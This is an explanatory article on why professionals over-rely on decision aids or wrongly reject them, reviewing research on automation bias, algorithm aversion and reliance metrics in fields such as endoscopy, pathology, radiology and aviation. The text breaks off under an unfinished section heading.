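# Why professionals over-rely on decision aids or reject them as counterproductive

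## What decision aids are and how professionals misuse them

A decision aid is a system that gives someone a recommendation, score, warning or draft answer and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use aids to warn of dangerous prescriptions, courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and child-protection agencies to rank incoming reports. Aids range from neural networks to tallies that a clerk could do on paper. Professionals can err by following an aid when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right.

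A professional can over-rely on a decision aid or wrongly reject it when faced with the same disagreement. For example, pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a stained tissue sample, which laboratories use to judge whether the sample is suitable for genetic testing. Suppose a pathologist estimates 30 per cent and the software then displays 60. If the true figure is 30, she over-relies on the software if she begins to doubt her count and reports 60. If the true figure is 60, she wrongly rejects the software if she remembers that it miscounted inflamed tissue last week, decides that it has done so again, and reports 30. Her first estimate and the software's figure are the same in both cases. Only the tissue differs, and the disagreement has put her reading of it in doubt.

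The case is invented, but the task is real. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made such estimates alone and then, at least two weeks later, made them again after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also led them to abandon correct first estimates for wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent.

### Names for the errors

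Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and to neglect evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as the pathologist does when she reports 60 for a slide that holds 30. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on experiments with automated monitoring aids, Skitka describes errors of commission as cases in which people follow an aid's directive without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. So if a doctor acts on a wrong recommendation and has nothing to check it against, the error is poor evidence of a bias.

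The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers first found it with older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, then in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. Since January 2025, evidence has also accumulated from tasks done with generative AI. According to the report, people follow wrong advice because they overlook cues that would reveal the error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. The size and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

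Their summary covers only over-reliance. The opposite failure is usually called algorithm aversion, a term that Dietvorst and colleagues popularized through their experiments. It means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well, for instance after seeing the algorithm err. A radiologist who ignores software that reads scans worse than she does is therefore not showing algorithm aversion.

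An override is any decision that departs from the aid's recommendation, whether the decision is correct or mistaken. If the pathologist reports 30 when the software displays 60, she has overridden it, regardless of the correct value for the slide. A hospital that counts overrides therefore learns how often its doctors disagree with the aid, but not who was right.

Perceived counterproductiveness is a professional's judgement that using an aid worsens decisions or that its burdens outweigh its benefits. The aid's accuracy is not enough to determine whether this judgement is right. Software that correctly warns a doctor forty times a week about a drug interaction she already knows about may still be more of a burden than a help. But she may be wrong to conclude that it is useless if the forty-first warning is about a lethal combination she would have missed.

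### Four kinds of aid

What the user sees determines what counts as following an aid or relying on the absence of an alert. Most of the systems that researchers have studied take one of four forms.

| Form | Example | Error of commission | Error of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | A warning that halts a prescription until the doctor responds | Cancelling a drug that the patient needed | Prescribing a dangerous combination that set off no alert |
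| Risk score | A number or colour band for the chance of reoffending, of sepsis or of harm to a child | Detaining or investigating someone because of a score that is too high | Looking no further because the score was low |
| Marked image or second reading | An outline around a suspicious spot on a mammogram, or a separate verdict on the whole scan | Recalling a healthy patient because of a marked but harmless spot | Missing a tumour in an area without marks |
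| Language model's written answer | A proposed diagnosis with reasons, or a draft report | Adopting a false statement from the text | Failing to consider a condition that the text leaves out |

An alert appears only occasionally and requires a response, which can be a single click. Users judge it by the times it interrupts them. A risk score accompanies every case, and a single outcome can hardly prove it wrong. If a man with a 20 per cent risk of reoffending does reoffend, that is consistent with the score, which implies that 20 in 100 such people will. Errors in a score show up across many cases, which few caseworkers or judges ever see together.

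When an aid marks an image, the professional can at least compare the marks with the image itself. But unless she reads the image before the marks appear, she has no independent judgement to compare them with.

A language model's answer combines a recommendation with the argument for it, and can mix true and false statements. Users can adopt part of the answer, or its framing, without deciding whether to accept or reject it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted toward the model's suggestions.

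### Trust and reliance

Much of the literature explains reliance by trust. *Trust in automation* (2004), a research review by Lee and See, distinguishes the two. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and it treats reliance as behaviour. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the aid shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

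Whether professionals rely on a decision aid often depends on circumstances as well as on how much they trust it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A caseworker who thinks little of a risk score may still follow it if every departure requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature.

Skitka found that students flying a simulated aircraft underrated a monitoring aid and over-relied on it in the same session. The aid's directives were correct 94 per cent of the time, but the students guessed about 82 per cent on average. Yet they followed most of the wrong directives, even though they knew their gauges were always accurate. A survey in which doctors report little trust in a product is therefore weak evidence about how they respond to its output in practice.

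### Two lines of research

Research on experts' resistance to decision aids is much older than research on over-reliance, and it began with a tally much like a modern risk score. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable, without weighting any of them. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided, while the tally produced a forecast for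 every one.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a formula. After a later correction to one study's statistics, the formula equalled or beat the professional in all of them. The book alarmed clinicians and prompted more comparisons. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies, on matters from psychiatric diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. They scored a study for one side only if the difference in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the professional did better in 8, and the other 64 were about even. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information the formula used, and more.

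Grove and Meehl saw the continued preference for unaided judgement, after 66 years of such results, as resistance to evidence. They rejected the reply that good clinicians use both methods, because anyone who has to predict what one patient or prisoner will do must still decide how to combine the facts. Their case for the formula's accuracy is strong, though nearly half of the studies were ties, which they thought it fair to count in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. Their case does not extend to the use of decision aids, because the studies compared people's predictions with formulas' predictions and did not test what happens when a person sees the formula's output and may overrule it. A better formula could improve that person's decisions, leave them unchanged or, if she overrules it in the wrong cases, bring very little benefit at great expense.

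The other tradition started in aviation, with the opposite worry that people relied on aids too much. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating routes and diagnosing malfunctions, and accident reports described crews who had let a faulty system carry on. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias then. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of "glass cockpits", in which electronic displays replace dials, through simulated flights with built-in opportunities for errors of omission and commission. In their account, pilots use an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" and so skip the search that would have shown the cue to be wrong. The aids still often helped. In an experiment Skitka ran with students, participants gave more correct responses in total with a monitoring aid than without it, but missed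 more of the events that it failed to announce.

Parasuraman and Riley brought both worries into one scheme in 1997, and their four terms are still the common coin of the field.

- **Use** is the operator's voluntary engaging or disengaging of automation.
- **Misuse** is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground without any intervention from the crew.
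- **Disuse** is the neglect or under-use of automation. Operators in some paper mills, again in Lee and See's account, rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.
- **Abuse** is the conduct of designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for what this does to the people who work with it.

Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so by including it they moved part of the blame away from the operator. They also named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

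The scheme fits professional judgement imperfectly in two ways. "Disuse" implies that the aid was worth using, so the term cannot describe a doctor who ignores an aid with good reason. Describing reliance as switching automation on or off also suits an autopilot better than it suits advice. Lee and See themselves call this a simplification, because reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, a pathologist who raises an estimate from 30 to 45 per cent after seeing an aid's estimate of 60 has neither fully accepted nor rejected the aid's figure.

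### Why one person shows both tendencies

The same professional can over-rely on a decision aid in some cases and wrongly reject it in others, without being generally credulous or stubborn. Suppose a doctor and an aid give different answers to a yes-or-no question in 100 cases, and the aid is right in 70 of them. If the doctor follows the aid in half of the cases but can't tell when it is right, she will on average follow it in 15 of the 30 cases where it is wrong and reject it in 35 of the 70 where it is right. If a training course persuades her to follow it in 80 cases, still unable to tell when it is right, her wrong rejections fall on average from 35 to 14, but she now follows 24 pieces of wrong advice. Following the aid every time would leave 30 errors, and to make fewer than that she has to distinguish its good advice from its bad.

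Lee and See name three properties of trust that that ability requires. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution when it changes with differences in capability, and high functional specificity when it applies to particular functions rather than the whole system. Suppose software reads common tumours very well and rare ones badly. A pathologist who trusts it moderately on all tumours may be about right on average, but will trust it too little on the common ones and too much on the rare ones.

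Professionals' confidence in their own skill also varies from task to task. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. If the same pattern holds within one person across tasks, a specialist will tend to dismiss an aid in her own field and rely on it outside that field, whether or not its accuracy differs between the two.

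The form of the aid can also produce both errors. A nurse on a ward where most alarms are false may learn to silence them without looking, yet still take a quiet monitor to mean that the patient is stable. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but more emergencies would then set off no alarm.

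## How over-reliance and under-reliance are measured

To tell whether someone misused a decision aid, researchers need the person's initial judgement, the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. Most experiments therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed the right advice, and found a similar procedure in 20 of them. But 20 of the 22 studied lay people or online crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks that did not match the participants' expertise.

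One trial, reported in *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists* (Meinikheim, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), recorded all four facts for practising doctors. In it, 22 endoscopists, who examine the gullet with a camera, watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus and judged whether each showed neoplasia (abnormal growth, including early cancer). Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and early growths in it are hard to see. An AI system classified each video and shaded suspicious areas on the screen. The correct answers came from laboratory analysis of tissue. Each endoscopist saw about half of the videos first without the AI and then with it, and the rest in the opposite order.

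Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, later sorted 1,034 of these decisions by whether the first judgement, the AI and the final decision were right. The original trial's percentages fit a set of 47 videos for the half in which the endoscopists judged alone first, and 49 for the half in which they began with the AI. The total of 1,034 is 22 times 47, so it covers the first half.

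| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreed with the AI and stayed right | 629 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Took good advice | 86 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice | 154 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Left a correct answer that matched the AI's | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted bad advice | 50 |
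| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Took bad advice | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept an error that matched the AI's | 79 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected an error that matched the AI's | 5 |

Some of these labels may be too simple. Meinikheim and colleagues counted a growth as found only if the endoscopist also marked the right spot for a biopsy. If Roser and colleagues did the same, the endoscopist in some of the 154 rejections may have accepted that there was a growth but marked the wrong place.

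### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

When an endoscopist and an AI are both right from the start, her final answer reveals little about how she uses its advice, because she would probably have given the same answer without it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure with two rates, which leave out cases where both started out right or both started out wrong.

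Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer:

took good advice ÷ (took good advice + rejected good advice) = 86 ÷ (86 + 154) = 35.8 per cent

Relative self-reliance covers the cases where she was first right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept the right answer:

resisted bad advice ÷ (resisted bad advice + took bad advice) = 50 ÷ (50 + 20) = 71.4 per cent

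Neither rate means much without the other. An endoscopist who never changed her mind would score 100 per cent on relative self-reliance and zero on relative AI reliance, and one who always followed the AI's advice would score the reverse. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 223 dermatologists tested had a relative self-reliance of about 86 per cent but a relative AI reliance of only about 10 per cent. The first figure alone would make their reliance look more appropriate than it was.

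Subtracting relative self-reliance from 100 per cent gives the rate at which people took bad advice. In the Barrett's trial, the endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 28.6 per cent of the disagreements where it was wrong and in 36 per cent of those where it was right, so they showed little sign of being able to tell its good advice from its bad. Even the small difference between these rates could be chance, because all of the bad advice came from seven videos.

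*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested advice from language models, divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. For the endoscopists this ratio is about 1.25, where 1 would mean that they followed both equally often. The ratio doesn't show how often people follow advice. Someone who accepts 2 per cent of good advice and 1 per cent of bad advice has a ratio of 2 but gets almost no benefit from the advice.

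The same paper also covers questions with more than two possible answers, where a person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. On questions from a law-school admission test, it counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, since the switch does not improve the answer. Schemmer and colleagues' two rates would leave out cases where both are wrong. A reader comparing rates from two studies therefore has to check how each study treated these cases.

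Researchers who report both rates can also detect changes that merely make people follow more advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice and found that explanations using examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, though the size of both effects was very uncertain. A single overall score can conceal this pattern, because if most advice is right, the score rises whenever people follow more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference well within chance, and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people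 tell correct advice from incorrect.

### Why agreement and override rates are not enough

If an aid displays its advice along with the case, organisations cannot record the judgement a professional makes before seeing the advice. They then use simpler measures, which researchers often report too.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the number of decisions that match the advice divided by all decisions. A high agreement fraction does not by itself show heavy reliance, because people may have agreed with the advice before seeing it. In the Barrett's trial, 814 of the 1,034 final decisions (78.7 per cent) matched the AI's answer, if two wrong answers count as a match, but 724 of the endoscopists' first judgements (70.0 per cent) had matched it before they saw it.

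The other 220 final decisions were overrides, a rate of 21.3 per cent. Of these, 165 were wrong and 55 were right. The override rate would have been the same if the AI had been wrong in 220 cases and the endoscopists had overridden it in exactly those cases.

The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the aid's answer, so it excludes cases where the two agreed from the start. For the endoscopists it was 106 of 310, or 34.2 per cent. But it counts the 86 switches that corrected an error together with the 20 that introduced one.

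For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. The pathologist who moved from 30 to 45 per cent when the software displayed 60 has a weight of advice of 0.5. That move was too small if the true figure is 60, too large if it is 30 and right if it is 45. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats the switch fraction and the weight of advice as descriptions of how people rely on AI, and measuring whether they should as a harder problem.

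Knowing the correct answers helps researchers measure over-reliance, but the results can still mislead if they don't also record people's first judgements. When the AI was wrong, the endoscopists' final decision was wrong in 99 of 154 cases. Raees and Papangelis describe a "traditional" view, used by ten of their 22 studies, that would count all 99 as over-reliance, a rate of 64 per cent. But in 79 of the 99, the endoscopist had made the error before seeing the advice. Bad advice displaced 29 per cent of correct first judgements.

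The AI may also have done some harm in those 79 cases, by confirming errors that the endoscopists would have caught on a second look without it. Testing this would have required another group of endoscopists who watched the videos twice without the AI.

### What the AI added to the endoscopists' accuracy

The table also shows how accurate the endoscopists and the AI were. The endoscopists' first judgements were right in 710 cases (629 + 11 + 50 + 20), or 68.7 per cent, and their final decisions were right in 770 (629 + 86 + 50 + 5), or 74.5 per cent. The AI alone was right in 880, or 85.1 per cent. The endoscopists' accuracy therefore rose by 5.8 percentage points but remained 10.6 points below the AI's.

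The gain of 5.8 points is the net result of four kinds of change.

| Change | Decisions | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Took good advice | 86 gained | +8.3 |
| Corrected an error that matched the AI's | 5 gained | +0.5 |
| Took bad advice | 20 lost | −1.9 |
| Left a correct answer that matched the AI's | 11 lost | −1.1 |
| Net | 60 gained | +5.8 |

Bad advice therefore lowered the endoscopists' accuracy by about 2 points. By rejecting good advice 154 times, they missed a gain of 14.9 points. The table does not show this missed gain because failing to correct an error leaves accuracy unchanged.

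Roser and colleagues attribute the 11 abandoned correct answers to algorithm aversion. This seems doubtful, since an endoscopist who distrusts the AI has no obvious reason to drop her own answer because the AI agrees with it. She may have changed her mind after watching the video again. Their abstract also overstates how common such changes were by calling them 9 per cent of initially correct diagnoses. They were 9 per cent of the 122 changes and 1.5 per cent of the 710 initially correct diagnoses.

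If a second viewing can produce errors, it can also produce corrections, so some of the 86 corrections may not be due to the AI. The endoscopists watched a second set of videos in the opposite order, starting with the AI. Non-experts were right in 67.5 per cent of these cases with the AI and in 67.1 per cent when they watched again without it. For the first set, which they began without the AI, Meinikheim and colleagues put non-experts' unaided accuracy at 68.6 per cent. So there is no sign of a benefit when the AI was present from the start, as it would be in a clinic. The comparison is loose, because the two sets contained different videos and the AI did worse on the second, where it was right on 38 of 49 (78 per cent).

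The counts also differ by expertise. Non-experts improved from 67.7 to 74.7 per cent, while experts improved from 71.3 to 73.8, ending slightly behind. Both groups resisted bad advice at about the same rate (71 and 72 per cent), but non-experts took 38 per cent of the good advice and experts only 28. This difference is only suggestive because there were so few experts, probably six. Roser and colleagues report 4 experts and 18 non-experts, but their totals of 282 and 752 decisions are 6 and 16 times 47, and the original trial also had 6 experts and 16 non-experts.

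### Would blind trust have been better?

If the endoscopists had always followed the AI, they would have made 110 more correct decisions, a gain of 10.6 percentage points. Roser and colleagues remark that "blind trust" in the AI would have produced correct assessments in around 16 per cent more cases. That figure matches the 165 cases (154 + 11), or 16.0 per cent of the total, in which the endoscopists ended up wrong and the AI was right, but it leaves out the 55 cases (50 + 5) in which they were right and the AI was wrong. The net gain is still almost twice what the endoscopists gained by using their own discretion.

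The usual definition of appropriate reliance, on which people should follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, can count a person's best choice as over-reliance. An endoscopist who always followed the AI would have given up a correct judgement in each of the 70 disagreements where the AI was wrong, and the definition counts each of these as over-reliance. But the AI was right in 240 of the 310 disagreements, so if she could not tell which ones, following it was her best choice in every case.

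In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of reliance leads to contradictions. When a person with an AI does better than she would alone but worse than the AI, she seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who use the usual definition often diagnose over-reliance in such cases, because they find that most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's errors. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when the two disagree. She over-relies if this probability is higher than it would be for a perfectly rational person with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. They then measure the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely separately from the loss due to following it in the wrong cases.

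Their full calculation requires data on what information each case offered, but the trial's counts allow a rough version. The endoscopists followed the AI in 106 of the 310 disagreements, and their final decisions were right in 136. If they had picked the 106 at random, they would have been right in about 128, so their judgement about when to follow the AI added about eight correct decisions. Choosing better cases without following the AI more often could have made them right in at most 176, a gain of 40. Following it every time would have made them right in 240, a gain of 104.

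Endoscopists could do better than always following the AI if something on the screen helped them tell its good advice from bad. One clue was the AI's shading, which stayed steady for more than three seconds on some videos and flickered on others. Across all 96 videos, the AI was right in 39 of the 47 cases where it used steady shading to flag a growth, but in only 8 of the 14 where the shading flickered, so endoscopists had more reason to trust their own judgement when it flickered. In interviews, though, many could give no specific reason for disregarding the AI except that it "did not feel right".

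### When more reliance becomes harmful

Blind trust would have made the endoscopists in this trial more accurate overall, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. When the AI classified a video correctly, an average of about 18 of the 22 endoscopists gave the right final answer, and blind trust would have corrected the other four. When the AI was wrong, an average of about eight gave the right final answer, and blind trust would have made all eight wrong. Blind trust therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI classifies almost two videos correctly for each one it gets wrong, an accuracy of about 66 per cent.

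The next table varies the number of videos that the AI gets right, assuming that the endoscopists would respond to good and bad advice as they did in the trial. Their unaided accuracy falls from row to row because the videos that the AI got wrong were harder for them too. On average, 10 of the 22 endoscopists judged these videos correctly at first, compared with 16 of 22 for the rest.

| Videos the AI gets right (of 47) | Endoscopists alone | Endoscopists with the AI | Blind trust in the AI |
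|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (as in the trial) | 68.7% | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| 35 | 65.8% | 69.6% | 74.5% |
| 31 | 63.4% | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| 27 | 61.1% | 61.9% | 57.4% |
| 23 | 58.8% | 58.0% | 48.9% |

If the AI got 27 videos right, it would still help the endoscopists slightly, but only because they rejected much of its advice. A course that persuaded them to trust it completely would lower their accuracy by more than 4 points. If the AI got only 23 right, they would do better without it.

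A real AI of that quality would probably also fail on easier videos, which more endoscopists judge correctly. Blind trust would then turn more correct decisions into wrong ones, and the accuracy below which it does harm would be higher than 66 per cent. The endoscopists might also notice the errors and rely on the AI less.

An aid's accuracy depends on the mix of patients. Growths appeared in 51 of the 96 videos, a far higher proportion than endoscopists meet in practice. The AI detected 92.2 per cent of the growths but correctly cleared only 68.9 per cent of the videos without one. Its accuracy on this mix was 81.3 per cent, about 10 points above that of non-experts who used it. If only 5 in 100 patients had a growth, and detection and clearance rates stayed the same, the AI's accuracy would be 70 per cent and that of non-experts using it 67 per cent. Non-experts would then gain only 3 points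 by always accepting the AI's answer.

Those 3 points would still matter a great deal to some patients, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equal errors. Among 1,000 such patients, 50 would have a growth. The AI alone would find 46 of them, and the non-experts using it would find 38. The AI alone would also raise slightly fewer false alarms (about 295, compared with 315).

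## Why professionals follow wrong advice and trust an aid's silence

The endoscopists in the Barrett's trial gave up 20 of 70 correct judgements when the AI contradicted them. An earlier experiment suggested that wrong advice can do far more damage. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for the most experienced.

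Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have graded the same images without one. Correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures, and the lower figures include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

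The experiment also does not show why the radiologists followed wrong suggestions. The suggestion may have changed how they saw the image, or they may have read the suggestion and barely looked at the image. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions about when people will err.

### Advice as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency of an early piece of information to pull later judgements toward it, even when that information is irrelevant. If advice works as an anchor, people's judgements will end up too close to it even when they examine the evidence themselves. This should happen whether the advice is right or wrong, and whether it comes from a machine or a colleague.

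Rosbach and colleagues looked for such a pull in their pathology experts' estimates of tumour-cell percentages. They fitted a statistical model that predicts an expert's final estimate from her first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Raising the AI's estimate for an image by 10 points would have raised the expert's final estimate by 4.4 points on average. The experts therefore gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. They gave it less weight when the AI was inaccurate, but it still influenced them.

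A weight of almost a half is not in itself a bias, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible. The weight may also overstate the AI's influence, because experts who look again may correct themselves without help, as the endoscopists may have done. If the AI is fairly accurate, such corrections tend to bring the experts' estimates closer to the AI's, so they would count as AI influence in the model.

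The results are more worrying near a clinical threshold. One common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, and Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert crossed the line to agree with it, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The study reports those 38 cases as a 7 per cent rate of automation bias. That is a share of all 560 estimates, so the rate must be higher among the cases where the expert was first right and the AI was wrong.

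Yet when the experts were not under time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. An aid can evidently improve estimates overall even when the decisions it switches from one side of a threshold to the other do slightly more harm than good.

### Advice in place of a search

In Mosier and Skitka's original account, people use an automated cue instead of looking for other evidence. If so, showing them the contrary evidence should prevent most errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. The errors should persist if people see that evidence but give it too little weight because it conflicts with the computer's advice.

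Skitka compared these explanations by giving 70 students a written scenario in which they were flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose 18 times which engine to turn off, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, given a similar scenario about an overheating car, also showed no overall preference. Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they check and then discount what they find.

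Checking took no effort in the scenarios, however, because the students had both readings and their reliability in writing and nothing else to attend to. In real tasks, failing to look cannot fully explain why people follow wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed a wrong recommendation after opening all the information they needed to refute it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

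Professionals' accounts of their decisions don't reliably show whether they checked an aid's advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which researchers reminded pilots of five indicators, besides the warning itself, that would confirm an engine fire, then gave them a false fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, yet they wrote afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. So a pilot may believe she checked the other indicators when she only expected them to agree with the warning.

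Clinicians have made similar errors with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the error led to unnecessary drug treatment. The computer's reading normally appears on the same page as the tracing, so clinicians could see the evidence against it.

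### The effort and attention that checking takes

If people skip checks to save effort, they should make more errors when checking takes more work. Lyell and colleagues tested this with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, who prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that the patient should not receive. For three patients the system gave no alerts, for three it correctly flagged the dangerous drug, and for three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

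The students nevertheless withheld the safe drug in 64.3 per cent of cases with a false alert, compared with 7.4 per cent of cases without alerts.

To vary the effort, the researchers made some cases simple, with three drugs and six pieces of information, and others complex, with eight drugs and 17 pieces. They predicted that students would follow more false alerts in complex cases, but students followed 69.2 per cent in simple cases and 64.2 per cent in complex ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The test was weak because the complex cases were hardly more difficult. Even without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug about as often in simple cases as in complex ones (45.8 and 48.3 per cent). Looking up a single drug also takes much the same effort whether the list has three drugs or eight.

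Workload might also matter by taking up the attention people need for checking, even when they are willing to check. If so, people should err more when they are hurried, interrupted or busy with another task. In some of the simple cases, Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation and found no significant effect on errors. They suggest that the interruption did little harm because the half-finished order was still on the screen when the student returned.

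Time pressure had a clearer effect on the pathology experts. Rosbach and colleagues gave them a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Under the countdown, the weight the experts put on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their final estimates were on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. A countdown is also unlike the pressure in a laboratory, where pathologists hurry because they have many slides to read.

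### Responsibility that seems shared

People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. A user who thinks of an aid as a teammate may leave part of the work to it. If so, she should make more errors the more she feels that the aid has taken over responsibility, and adding a second person may increase checking less than expected.

Skitka found the first pattern among the students who flew a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the events it failed to announce (0.44). But the students answered these questions after the flights, so those who had left the work to the aid may simply have been describing what they had done. The belief that the aid made them more accurate correlated with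 errors almost as strongly.

In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, telling both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. The pairs did no better than the students working alone. This is consistent with social loafing, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which may have left them little attention for the gauges.

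If shared responsibility causes errors, holding individuals accountable should reduce them. Mosier and colleagues tried this with professional pilots and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general.

Aviation Today offers deference to authority as another explanation. People may obey a computer as they would a superior, especially if they believe it is smarter than they are. Unlike anchoring, deference predicts that wrong advice from a computer will mislead more people than the same advice from a colleague.

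### Accepting advice that one trusts less

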